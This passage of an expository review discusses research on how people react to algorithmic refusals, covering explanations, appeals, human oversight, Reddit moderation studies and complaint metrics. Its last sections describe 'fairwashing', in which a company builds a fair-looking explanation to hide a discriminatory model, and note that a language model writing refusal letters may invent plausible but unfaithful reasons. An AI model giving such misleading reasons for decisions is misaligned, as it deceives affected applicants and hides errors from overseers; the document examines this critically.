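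Yurrita and colleagues also asked participants to rate how fair the decision process was overall. Each extra point in their rating of procedural fairness was associated with a 0.87-point higher rating of overall fairness, compared with 0.27 points for informational fairness. These are correlations between answers from the same people, so they don't show that a bank should spend its money on appeals rather than explanations.

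The finding on appeals needs to be replicated. An earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Yurrita and colleagues cite, tested several designs for appeals against algorithmic decisions, and none improved perceived fairness. The two results do not directly conflict, however, because asking people about an appeals process is different from asking them about a decision they could appeal.

The finding on human oversight agrees with Wang and colleagues' experiment on Amazon's online workers, where staff review had no significant effect. But in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found that human oversight made a large difference in two experiments with 7,651 people. Participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human who saw the algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. The combined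 procedure seemed as fair to them as a purely human one. The researchers varied how carefully the human reviewed the case, and even minimal scrutiny was enough to close the gap in perceived fairness between algorithmic and human decisions.

The type of review may explain the difference. In the court cases, a human always made the final decision. Kim's bank involved an employee only when the algorithm was unsure, so participants could not know whether anyone had looked at Kim's application. Some may have worried that an employee's involvement would make the process less consistent, since oversight slightly lowered ratings of consistency and lack of bias. People are also used to seeing a judge in court, while many already expect a computer to assess a loan.

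The combined procedure closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. If Carol's bank has an officer spend ten seconds on each refusal, some applicants may think the process is fairer even though hardly any decisions change.

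An appeal could also make a refusal seem fairer without making people more likely to accept it. Yurrita and colleagues measured only perceived fairness. A bank that introduces an appeals process makes refusals easier to contest, so it may get both better fairness ratings and more appeals. Carol may think better of the bank because it lets her appeal, and still send in her wedding orders and ask for the van money again.

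### Whether people want a human so that someone will listen

Critics of automated courts often argue that people want a human judge because a machine can't listen. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this argument by asking participants in the bail study four more questions about the judge. They estimated how much of the algorithm's lower fairness rating each answer could explain. If accuracy explained all of it, for example, people who thought the human and the algorithm equally accurate would also rate them equally fair.

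| Belief about the procedure | Share of the algorithm's penalty explained |
|---|---|
| John felt he had a good chance to voice his arguments | 2.0% |
| The judge understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| The judge considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
| The judge's decisions are usually correct | 29.3% |

People seem to have doubted the algorithm's competence more than its ability to listen, even though the researchers had described it as very accurate. If so, courts might be able to narrow the gap by publishing evidence that the algorithm makes fewer mistakes. But the researchers could not randomly assign these beliefs, and someone who dislikes automated judges may call them both unfair and inaccurate, which would make accuracy seem more important than it is. The researchers adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but not for general dislike of machines.

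A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points, so people care about being heard, despite the figure of 2 percent. Human and algorithmic judges held hearings equally often, so the type of judge made little difference to John's chance to speak. That chance therefore does little to explain why people prefer a human judge. The 12 percent for understanding fits the critics' argument better, because someone can let John speak without understanding him.

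Yurrita and colleagues' results give the critics more support. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal. The rating rose to −0.81 when Kim could send objections and new information to the same system, and to −0.65 when a new human would reconsider the original information. Both ratings were still below zero, so participants thought Kim had little say even with an appeal. They rated Kim's voice at least as high with the human reviewer as with the other appeal, although Kim could not tell the reviewer anything new. In their comments, 47 of the 267 participants asked for a chance to talk to a person, often to negotiate or explain special circumstances.

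In the 2026 court experiments, a procedure in which a judge barely reviewed the algorithm's recommendation seemed as fair to participants as a fully human one. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that people want a human to listen, since such a judge is not listening closely. The judge is not being thorough either, so the belief about thoroughness that explained 27 percent of the penalty in the earlier study does not easily explain this result. Participants may have assumed that even a quick look would catch serious mistakes. They may also have wanted a person to take responsibility for the decision, and they could at least blame a judge who signed the order.

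## What people do after a real refusal

Most of the experiments described so far ended with a rating scale. Outside the laboratory, people whose purchase is refused or whose post is removed can also complain, appeal, try again or leave, and companies record much of what they do. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from an online shopping platform and from Reddit, a discussion site. The refusals there are real, though less is at stake than in Carol's case.

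### One extra sentence

The shopping platform gave every refused customer the same near-placebo explanation, and for every seventh declined purchase (about 2,340 of 16,399) it added a sentence about protecting customers' financial well-being. Customers who read the extra sentence were 7.4 percent less likely to contact support, and their purchase completion rate did not drop. When they did contact support, their cases closed nearly two hours sooner on average. In *Denied by an (unexplainable) algorithm*, Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2022) use this experiment to argue that companies can soften a refusal without revealing how their algorithm works.

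The size of the effect depends on how many of the other customers contacted support. According to INSEAD Knowledge, all of them did. If so, the sentence lowered the contact rate from 100 to 92.6 percent, and about 170 people who would have complained did not. But a rate of 100 percent is hard to believe, because some customers would normally just shop elsewhere. The platform's software may have opened a support case automatically for many blocked purchases, or the article may have simplified the result.

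If half of the other customers contacted support, a 7.4 percent fall would be 3.7 percentage points. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, the Marketing Science Institute's announcement of a talk about the research, calls the fall significant. With groups of this size, a relative fall of 7.4 percent is statistically significant only if at least about 26 percent of the other customers contacted support. The true reduction is therefore probably between about 2 and 7.4 percentage points, which is small, but achieving it cost the company nothing.

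The purpose itself may not have produced the reduction. The algorithm checked whether buyers had enough money in their accounts, but it let some trusted customers go ahead, assuming they would soon top up. The phrase "customer-related issues" is vague, but a reference to financial well-being hints that the balance was too low. A customer who understood the hint could add money and try again without calling anyone. The hint could also explain why cases closed sooner, though Tomaino and his co-authors attribute this to calmer customers.

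The completion rate helps to show whether the silent customers had given up. If a third of blocked purchases normally went through, and everyone whom the sentence kept from calling abandoned the purchase instead, completion would have fallen by about 2.5 percentage points. An experiment of this size would miss a fall that small about one time in three, so the result is some, but not strong, evidence against customers giving up in large numbers.

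Tomaino and colleagues first circulated *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* in December 2020. In an early abstract, they stressed that people perceive purpose explanations as fair. In the revised abstract, they attribute the benefit to "the justifications they may offer".

In the team's laboratory studies, when participants could retake a visual perception test, those who received a causal explanation of where they had gone wrong were more likely to retake it, and more satisfied, than those who received a purpose explanation or none. When nobody could retake the test, the two kinds of explanation satisfied people equally, and both did better than no explanation. Carol can pay down her cards and reapply, so she should be more likely to do so after the causal letter than after the purpose letter.

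Some participants who got unexpected extra questions read that the researchers had singled them out to get more work from them without paying for it. This explanation satisfied them less than one about the study's scientific aims, but more than no explanation. Perhaps they valued the candour, or preferred a bad reason to guessing.

In the last study, everyone learned the purpose of the extra questions. Some also learned how an algorithm had selected the questions, while others read that it was "a complicated black-box algorithm which cannot be explained". Those told it couldn't be explained were the least satisfied and thought the process least fair. Describing how the algorithm worked made no difference to either rating. A company with an opaque model may therefore get better ratings if it states the model's purpose and doesn't mention that it can't explain how the model works.

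### What Reddit users say after a removal

Reddit's volunteer moderators remove posts that break their community's rules, often with automated tools. Some moderators explain their removals and others don't. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 people a few hours after they had a post removed. 24 percent agreed that the removal was fair, and about 60 percent disagreed.

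Roughly 40 percent of respondents said they had received an explanation for the removal of their post. They thought the removal fairer and were slightly more likely to say they would post in the same subreddit again, with standardised coefficients of 0.384 for fairness and 0.088 for posting again. Dividing these by 0.49, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable with 40 percent yes answers, gives the difference between people with and without an explanation. That difference was about 0.8 standard deviations for fairness but only 0.2 for the intention to post again, which people may not have acted on.

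The figure for fairness is probably too high as well. Reddit did not automatically notify people of removals, and 42 percent of the respondents learned of theirs from the researchers' invitation. Few of them can have received an explanation, so many people in the comparison group had only just learned that their post had been removed. Some of the difference may therefore come from being notified of the removal rather than from the explanation. Only 8.2 percent of the people contacted completed the survey, and they may have felt more strongly about their removals than the rest.

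Among people who received an explanation, those who learned something new from it thought the removal was fairer, but they were no more likely to say they would post again. Whether they thought a human or a bot had written the explanation made no detectable difference, and neither did whether it came as a public comment or a private message. A moderator in the forum discussion *Transparency in moderation really matters* expected public correction to cause much more resentment, because people hate "being 'shamed' publicly".

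People who had read the subreddit's rules before posting thought the removal was less fair than people who had not read them did. One wrote, "I read the rules and my submission was within the guidelines". Publishing the criteria in advance can therefore give people grounds to object, especially if the moderators apply them inconsistently. Carol might object more if the bank published its lending criteria and she believed she met them.

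About 18 percent accepted the removal as appropriate, but some of them did not intend to change. One was a football fan who hated the New England Patriots and kept posting inappropriate material in the team's subreddit, despite repeated removals. Another posted religious messages and was content "even if only one person repents". Both accepted the moderators' decisions in that they did not contest them, but they planned to break the same rules again.

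### What they do next

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts to study what users did rather than what they intended. Users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

Moderators choose whom to give reasons, and that choice alone could produce this result. Suppose they remove posts by 600 well-meaning newcomers, 10 percent of whom will break the rules again, and by 400 trolls, 50 percent of whom will. They give reasons to 80 percent of the newcomers and 20 percent of the trolls. Even if the reasons have no effect, 88 of the 560 people who received reasons (16 percent) will offend again, compared with 172 of the 440 who received none (39 percent). A researcher who could not tell newcomers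 from trolls might conclude that explanations cut repeat offences by more than half.

Researchers can adjust for each user's history, but not for everything a moderator notices in a post. Subreddits that explain their removals may also have clearer rules or more patient members. People who leave Reddit have no later posts to remove, so if a curt explanation drove the worst offenders away, the users who stayed would have fewer removals on average even if nobody had learned anything.

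Having a post removed can also change behaviour. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) examined ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions. It compared the last comment people wrote before moderators removed an earlier one with the first comment they wrote afterwards. People broke the rules less often after the removal, particularly outside the discussion where the removed comment had appeared. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of losing the comment from the effect of any reason the moderators gave. To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers need a comparison group whose posts were removed without one.

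Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu followed about 10,000 users and 99,000 posts in 40 Reddit communities. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) reports that users broke fewer rules and received more upvotes after moderators removed one of their posts. They improved more when moderators gave them an explanation or guidelines. The same question about the moderators' choice applies here, but the finding agrees with the larger study.

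Explanations may also affect people who only see them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) covers 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users of two large subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/science, over 13 months. The researchers matched people who had seen a removal explanation in June 2022 with similar people who had not, and found that the first group went on to post and interact more. But they could match people only on recorded behaviour, and those who saw explanations may already have been becoming more involved in the subreddit and would have posted more anyway. These bystanders also had no refusal of their own to accept, so the finding concerns participation rather than acceptance.

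### Bots, moderators and millions of explanations

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, analysed 11.8 million removals on Reddit between January 2021 and December 2025. Every removal came with an explanation, so the study compares explanations with one another and can't show whether giving one is better than giving none. The explanations came from bots, moderators' personal accounts, or shared "modteam" accounts that don't reveal which moderator acted.

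Zhou and colleagues estimated two probabilities for each user. S is the probability of self-censorship, meaning a sharper drop in posting than 95 percent of users show. R is the probability of resistance, meaning an unusually high rate of further removals. Compliance is the probability of neither:

compliance = (1 − S) × (1 − R)

A user with S = 0.10 and R = 0.05 would have a compliance score of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Under this definition, someone who ignores the explanation and breaks the same rule without getting caught counts as compliant.

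Users who heard from a bot complied most. Their average compliance score was 0.045 higher than for users who heard from a personal account and 0.078 higher than for those who heard from a team account. They were also less likely to stop posting, by 0.072 and 0.085 respectively. Differences in resistance were too small to matter. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a bot's message seems impersonal and bound by rules, while a team account is neither clearly human nor clearly automated, so appealing to it feels hopeless.

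A simpler explanation is that bots handle easier cases. By the study's counts, about 73 percent of the bots' explanations concerned either the user's account, such as one that was too new, or the format of the post, compared with 29 percent of the explanations from moderators' personal accounts. Someone whose account is too new can wait a week and post again, and will then appear to have complied. The bots' advantage appeared in every category of violation, which is evidence against this explanation. But even within a category, moderators presumably program bots to catch the obvious cases and handle the arguable ones themselves.

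The kind of violation made more difference than the kind of explanation. Average compliance was 0.878 after formatting violations and 0.765 after harmful or illegal content. Some of this gap may come from differences between the people, since those who post threats probably differ from those who forget a tag in a title.

Causal reasoning and a warm tone in the explanations were also associated with less resistance from users, while longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more, especially after harmful content. Long messages may annoy people, as some researchers suspected from experiments on transparency, but it is equally possible that moderators write longer messages to users who have already argued with them.

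### Trials at the keyboard and the roadside

Random assignment would remove the moderators' choice from the comparison. Some trials in online communities have tested messages that people see before they post. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes a large randomised trial on Twitter in which Katsaros and colleagues asked people to reconsider offensive replies. Fewer people sent them, and those who had seen the prompt also wrote fewer offensive tweets later. On Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, Kim and colleagues found that showing new community members a single screen of guidelines reduced the number of comments reported to moderators. These results fit fairness heuristic theory's idea that early information has the most influence, but the participants had not yet been refused anything.

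In two further randomised trials with 200,000 Nextdoor users, filtering offensive content changed what people saw but not how they behaved. Although filtering is different from explaining a removal, the result is a reason to be cautious about observational studies, in which nearly every form of moderation seems to improve behaviour.

In hiring, the letter explaining the university's hiring freeze led more applicants to try again later, and it remains one of the clearest examples of an explanation changing behaviour. Public services have also tested explanations, but sometimes on their staff. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) report a field experiment in which counsellors at a public employment service used a predictive model. They argue that an explanation can draw a counsellor's attention to one fact that conflicts with her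 expectations and away from others that matter. This might change the decision about a job seeker, but the experiment can't show how job seekers react to a refusal.

Police forces in Australia and Scotland have tested fair process in field trials of roadside stops. The drivers had not been refused anything, but a police stop also imposes a burden. In the Queensland trial (Mazerolle, Antrobus, Bennett and Tyler, 2013), police breath-tested drivers at 60 roadside operations. In a randomly assigned half of these, officers followed a script that explained why they were testing people, said they had chosen drivers at random, and gave drivers a chance to speak. Drivers who heard the script thought the police had treated them more fairly and were more satisfied with the encounter.

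MacQueen and Bradford adapted the trial for 20 road-policing units in Scotland and reported the opposite result in 2015. Drivers' trust in the officers who stopped them and satisfaction with their conduct fell relative to the comparison units. Drivers' general view of the police did not change.

The two trials differed in ways that could explain this. Queensland's officers followed a script during very brief encounters, whereas the Scottish officers had a list of points to work into longer conversations and a leaflet to hand out. Most Scottish drivers were also already satisfied, which left less room for improvement. Researchers later found that some Scottish officers resented how their managers had introduced the trial, and drivers may have noticed. Grudging delivery is less of a risk for a bank, because a letter arrives as written, but a new letter may also add little if the old one was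 decent.

Both trials relied on questionnaires that few drivers returned, about 13 percent in Queensland and 7 percent in Scotland. The trials tested fair process under real conditions but measured mainly what people said afterwards, so they can't show whether drivers complained less or drove more soberly.

### Three reasons for fewer complaints

In an invented example, Carol's bank changes its refusal letter and complaints fall from 15 to 12 per 100 refusals. A complaint reaches the bank only if the applicant disagrees with the decision, thinks complaining is worth the trouble, and gets through. The complaint rate is the product of these three proportions, so a fall in any one of them reduces it.

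| | Disagree with the refusal | Of those, try to complain | Of those, get through | Complaints per 100 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old letter | 50% | 40% | 75% | 15 |
| Acceptance | 40% | 40% | 75% | 12 |
| Resignation | 50% | 32% | 75% | 12 |
| Obstruction | 50% | 40% | 60% | 12 |

The bank's complaint statistics are the same for acceptance, resignation and obstruction. Acceptance means that the letter has persuaded some applicants that the refusal was right. Resignation means that as many applicants disagree with the refusal as before, but fewer think a complaint would help. Obstruction means that applicants try to complain but give up partway through.

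A rise in complaints is ambiguous too. If Carol called about a card she had already paid off, a bank that judged its letters only by complaints would count her call against the letter, even though the letter had allowed her to find the mistake.

Obstruction can be very effective. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) showed this in a randomised experiment on r/pics, a subreddit with more than 29 million members. Over four months in 2022, 880 people appealed against bans. Half had their messages go straight to the moderators. The others first had to complete a form that asked them to describe what they had done, say which rule they had broken, explain how they would behave in future, and pick out acceptable comments from a list of five. People who finished it typically took less than five minutes.

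Of the 442 people who had to complete the form, 311 gave up. The researchers had hoped it would discourage insincere and abusive appeals, and it did. Only 5 of the 57 people who had written toxic messages finished it. But only a third of the others finished it. About 259 of them gave up, though nothing in the form had persuaded them that their bans were fair.

Atreja and colleagues found that the moderators granted 42 appeals (9.5 percent) in the group with the form and 48 (11 percent) in the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance. People whose first message resembled past successful appeals were also more likely to finish, which suggests that many who dropped out would have lost anyway. But the experiment was too small to rule out harm to people with good cases, because the margin of error extends to a loss of about 5.5 percentage points, or half of all successful appeals.

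The moderators also replied to 80 percent of the appeals they saw from the group with the form, and 60 percent from the other group. But many people gave up on the form, and they might reasonably say that nobody had listened. Among everyone who tried to appeal, 24 percent of the group with the form got a reply from a person, compared with 60 percent of the other group.

In an earlier pilot of the system, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they did not know why they had been banned, although the message announcing the ban gave the reason. Refused bank applicants who are less determined than these people, who were motivated enough to appeal and finish the form, may absorb even less of a bank's letter. If so, the letter's wording can hardly affect what they do.

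A company can also avoid appeals by not offering any. Mother Jones' *Your Online Purchase Might Get Declined for No Reason* (2018) describes how Michael Green ordered headphones and heard nothing for days. The seller then told him that Riskified, a company that screens orders for fraud, had rejected his order. Riskified told him it had no further information. "There was no explanation, no appeal," he said. After *The Wall Street Journal* contacted Riskified, the company's chief executive said the refusal had been a mistake. If Green had bought his headphones elsewhere, nobody would have counted him as dissatisfied or wrongly rejected.

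Other records can help separate the three reasons. If a new letter persuades people whose refusals were correct, a larger share of the remaining appeals should succeed. On r/pics, the share of successful appeals among those the moderators saw rose from 11 to 32 percent. But the share can also rise when an obstacle stops mostly weak cases and some strong ones, so the number of successful appeals matters too. A bank could count the customers who start its appeal form but don't finish it, and ask a random sample of refused applicants who didn't appeal whether they agree with the decision.

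A bank could also review a random sample of refusals that nobody contested. It would have to check the actual card balances and incomes, because a successful appeal doesn't necessarily mean that the original decision was wrong. On r/pics, for example, moderators often lifted a ban because the person showed regret. If the bank found as many errors in the uncontested refusals as in the appealed ones, it could not treat its customers' silence as a sign that the model had been right.

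## When explanations win acceptance for wrong decisions

A bank that found many errors among its uncontested refusals would have to rethink what its refusal letters should achieve. Most studies of explanations count higher ratings or fewer complaints as success. That makes sense for correct refusals, because applicants who accept them avoid a pointless appeal. But an applicant who accepts a wrong refusal goes without a loan she should have had, and the bank loses a good customer without learning of its mistake. A good explanation should therefore make applicants more likely to accept correct refusals and less likely to accept wrong ones.

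### What an average hides

In an invented example, a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, and 100 of the refusals are wrong. With the bank's old letter, half of the applicants accept the refusal and half contest it, whether or not the bank was right. The bank then tries two new letters. The soothing letter makes all applicants more likely to accept the refusal, while the revealing letter helps them see whether the bank made a mistake.

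| | Old letter | Soothing letter | Revealing letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals accepted, of 900 | 450 (50%) | 630 (70%) | 720 (80%) |
| Wrong refusals accepted, of 100 | 50 (50%) | 70 (70%) | 30 (30%) |
| Average acceptance | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| Refusals contested | 500 | 300 | 250 |
| Share of contested refusals that were wrong | 10% | 10% | 28% |

Compared with the old letter, the soothing letter leaves 20 more wrong refusals uncontested, and the revealing letter leaves 20 fewer. The revealing letter also halves the number of cases the bank has to review, yet those cases include 70 wrong refusals instead of 50.

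In this example the revealing letter also has the highest average acceptance, but a bank can't count on that. Correct refusals are nine times as common as wrong ones, so they largely determine the average. The average would still be 75 percent if all 100 wrongly refused applicants accepted their refusals and 650 of the other 900 did. A bank that knew only the average couldn't tell whether 30 or 100 applicants had accepted a wrong refusal.

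An organization comparing two refusal letters needs separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong refusals, so it must find out which refusals were wrong. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 50 to 30 percent in how often people accept wrong refusals, it would need about 93 wrong refusals for each letter. If one refusal in ten is wrong, its staff would have to check about 930 refusals per letter.

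Some mistakes are easier for an applicant to recognise than others. Carol can spot a wrong card balance, but she can't tell whether the model scores women lower. And if the model wrongly predicts that she would default, neither she nor the bank can prove the mistake, because she never got the loan.

### Whether people notice an unfair model

Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, apply a similar standard to whole systems, arguing that an explanation should make a system seem fairer if and only if the system is fair. They designed an experiment to test this from the applicant's side, in which participants would read about refused home loans. Half would see decisions from a model that approved men and women at equal rates, and half from a model that decided mostly by gender. Each participant would see one of the four styles of explanation that Binns and colleagues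 had compared, except for a control group, which would see none. A style would pass if people rated the fair model clearly higher than the unfair one.

Schoeffer and Kuehl published their study design without results. Even an explanation style that passed their test might not help Carol, because a model that is fair to women in general can still refuse her over a clerical error. The closest evidence from people with something at stake comes from Wang and colleagues' experiment with Amazon's online workers. The workers reacted more strongly to a biased algorithm when the organisation published details of how it worked.

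In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) had already run a related test with onlookers. They trained a model that could use race to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. In 23 of roughly 1,000 test cases, changing only the defendant's race changed the prediction. They trained a second version on data adjusted to remove most of the racial bias. They then asked 160 American online workers to rate the fairness of six predictions each, using the same four styles of explanation.

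The workers rated the biased model less fair than the adjusted one, and predictions that depended on race less fair than the others. The second difference was clearer with explanations of the individual case than with explanations of the whole model. It was most obvious with counterfactuals, where workers read that a white defendant with the same record would have received a different prediction. When a counterfactual didn't mention race, its simplicity could be reassuring. One worker found a rationale "so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair".

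A counterfactual about race lowered ratings only among workers who already thought it unfair to use race. The third of workers who thought it fair or had no view rated the biased model no lower than the adjusted one. The advantage of counterfactuals in exposing the biased model was statistically significant only after the researchers took these opinions into account. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it shows which explanation styles expose discrimination best but not whether any of them is better than no explanation.

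The workers also had an easy task, because the explanations explicitly mentioned race. Lenders seldom give such a clear sign of discrimination. US law forbids them to consider gender, for example, but a model can still discriminate through a proxy, a fact closely associated with gender.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared the two situations. Its 350 American participants took part as users of a model, not as loan applicants. They judged whether applicants would repay on time after the model gave its own prediction, which was favorable for 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. One version of the model used gender, and another used the applicant's university and marked down graduates of women's colleges. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each fact about the applicant had counted toward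 the prediction.

Participants who saw a chart showing gender rated the model less fair than people who saw no chart, while a chart showing the university had no detectable effect on ratings. But participants who saw either chart approved fewer women than those who saw none. Even those who could see the model using gender were more likely to go along with its predictions, perhaps because the chart helped them rationalise the results.

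Goyal and colleagues had added genders to real loan records so that women repaid late more often, and following the model therefore made participants more accurate on average. This makes the study better evidence that explanations can make people go along with unequal treatment than that they can make people accept mistakes. But when the model used gender openly, the charts also led participants to reject more applicants who would have repaid.

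Participants did better after the researchers told them that the model favoured men and that models can discriminate through proxies. Those who also had the charts then recognised that the university model was unfair, and they approved more women. Carol would need similar help. She can't learn from a letter about her own case how often the bank approves women, but the bank could publish that figure.

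A smaller study seems more encouraging. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to decide parole cases alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. They measured the gap between each participant's denial rates for Black and white candidates, regardless of which group the participant denied more often. The average gap was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 19 with recommendations and 14 when the chart was added.

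But each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer cases. Someone who flipped a coin for every candidate would show average gaps of 27, 20 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not matter, but the coin-flipper's gaps are almost the same as their participants'. They also filled the charts with random numbers, so participants couldn't have used them to work out which recommendations to distrust. The study therefore gives little reason to think that such charts reduce bias.

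### Whether people notice a wrong score

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), a study from Saarland University in Germany, tested mistakes directly. Its 218 participants were also users, and about 40 percent had recruiting experience. They read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, saw an algorithm's score for each and gave their own rating from 0 to 100. Three of the scores were accurate. The researchers had set the other three 40 percent below the applicants' true suitability, which they had estimated from the judgments of six psychology graduate students.

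Half of the participants also saw a chart of how five qualifications had affected each score. When the scores were wrong, the charts were wrong too, and the researchers meant this to help participants notice the errors by comparing the charts with the CVs. For instance, one chart showed that an applicant's grades and English had lowered his score, although his CV listed above-average grades and fluent English.

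People did notice problems with the wrong scores. Their ratings differed from these scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate ones. But participants who saw charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't, by about a third of a standard deviation. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. Participants who saw charts also felt that they understood the algorithm better, rating their understanding at 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.58 without charts.

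Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that charts would make wrong scores more surprising, and found no sign of it. The finding that people stayed closer to wrong scores came from an exploratory analysis. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for the difference in the charts' effect between accurate and wrong scores, but its test statistic implies about 0.007. That is still unlikely to be chance, but someone should repeat the experiment with this as the main prediction.

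If refused applicants reacted as these users did, a detailed letter would do most harm to the people the bank had wrongly refused. But applicants differ from users in what they know and what they have to lose. Carol knows her own finances and wants the van, so she will look hard for a mistake, whereas a recruiter reading a stranger's CV has little to lose from a wrong score. She is probably better than a user at catching errors in her data, but she is worse placed to notice a pattern across decisions, because she sees one while a loan officer sees hundreds.

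### Fitting a fair explanation to an unfair model

A company can design an explanation to hide a model's mistakes, whereas the explanations discussed so far mostly described what the model had actually done or were meant to reveal its mistakes. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values, and shows how a company could do this automatically.

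They imagine a group of customers who complain that a company's opaque model is unfair and ask how it reached its decisions. The company looks for a simpler model to show them:

1. It runs the customers' records through the opaque model and notes each decision.
2. It searches for short lists of if-then rules that reproduce those decisions. A list loses points for each disagreement with the opaque model, for treating men and women differently, and for length.
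3. It collects dozens of lists that score well, keeps those that are less than half as unfair as the opaque model, and presents the one that agrees with the model most often.

In symbols, the search minimises

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where disagreement is the share of decisions the list gets wrong, and unfairness is the difference between the shares of men and women who get the favourable result. A company that raises β gets a list that looks fairer but matches its model less well.

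Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on American census data, with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women was 13 percentage points in the opaque model's predictions and 5.8 points in the best list's, yet the list and the model made the same prediction for 91 percent of people. The method worked less well on data about reoffending, where the racial gap fell from 17 points to 8 but agreement was only 75 percent.

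A list can hide a large gap between men and women while differing from the model's decisions for very few people. Suppose Carol's bank approves 60 of 100 men and 47 of 100 women. A list that approves the same people plus seven more women cuts the gap from 13 points to 6 and still matches 193 of the 200 decisions. If the bank's model refused those seven because they were women, the list differs from the model only in the cases where it discriminated. The bank can still use the list to give every other refused woman a reason that has nothing to do with gender.

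The seven could object that the list would have approved them. But Aïvodji and colleagues also have a version for individual complaints, which considers only the complainant and the people most like her. It looks for a list that gives her the same result as the opaque model but treats men and women in that group equally. With enough weight on fairness, it found a list with no gap between men and women for every woman they tried it on in the census data. This is easy to achieve, because the list has to match only one person's decision. A rule that refused everybody would also match her refusal and have no gap.

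The method leaves some evidence. The lists tended to match the opaque model slightly less well on new people than on the group they were built for, so a regulator could test a bank's explanation on new applicants, though Carol can't do that with only one letter.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested their method on data, so they don't show that people would believe the explanations it produces. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, come closer to testing that, although none of their explanations was false. They paid 600 people to judge whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers, with a bonus for accuracy. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, including six errors that fit gender stereotypes. The AI labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

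*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article by Gallaga, describes an experiment in which some participants saw highlighted words that were relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". Others saw highlighted gendered words, such as "husband" and "wife", from a second model that made the same recommendations. A third group saw no highlighting. People who saw gendered words thought the AI was less fair. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it than people who saw relevant words, but their overrides were no more accurate.

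Neither kind of highlighting made people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Highlighting the relevant words led them to follow the stereotypes more often, for instance by taking more men for professors, which widened the gap in error rates between men and women. As with the soothing letter, a respectable-looking explanation led people to accept recommendations whether or not they were right. A fairwashed explanation can probably have the same effect as an honest one.

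### How faithful a reason has to be

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) points out that people seldom expect explanations of each other's decisions to describe what happens in the brain. They explain a lenient sentence by saying that the judge believed the offender was sorry and wanted to rehabilitate him. Zerilli argues that an explanation in similar terms is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, even if it doesn't reveal how the model works inside, provided that it tracks the system's behaviour.

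Fairwashing shows why that proviso matters. The fairwashed list tracked the bank's model closely, matching 193 of 200 decisions, but it failed where gender decided the result. Zerilli's standard could still work if tracking included what the model would do when an applicant's details change. The bank would then have to show that its explanation correctly predicts the decision when only the applicant's gender changes, or when Carol pays off her cards. The fairwashed list would fail this test, but an explanation could pass it without describing the model's inner workings.

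The same test applies to reasons written by language models. A bank can now use one to write each refused applicant a polite, specific letter at little cost. If the bank supplies the actual reasons from a scorecard, the letter can be faithful. If it supplies only Carol's application and the result, the language model has to guess. A letter blaming her high card balance may convince her even if the balance had nothing to do with the decision, because it is a plausible reason for refusing almost anyone who has one. A language model that makes the decision itself may also give an unfaithful reason.

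A bank could adapt the prediction test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to its letters. A second model would predict the bank's decisions on altered versions of Carol's application, with and without her letter. The predictions should be more accurate with the letter if it correctly gives her card debt as the reason. If it gives her income as the reason and income played no part, they should be no more accurate and may be less so.

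Persuasiveness needs a separate test, because a letter could earn high fairness ratings without improving the predictions. Hunsicker and colleagues warn that language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, but their experiment used only bar charts, and none of the experiments above tested letters written by a language model. Henning and Langenbach's participants rated case-specific reasons much fairer than placebos, and had no way to check whether the reasons were true. A specific but invented reason might therefore be rated as fair as a true one. With a placebo, a careful reader can at least tell from its vagueness that she has learned nothing.

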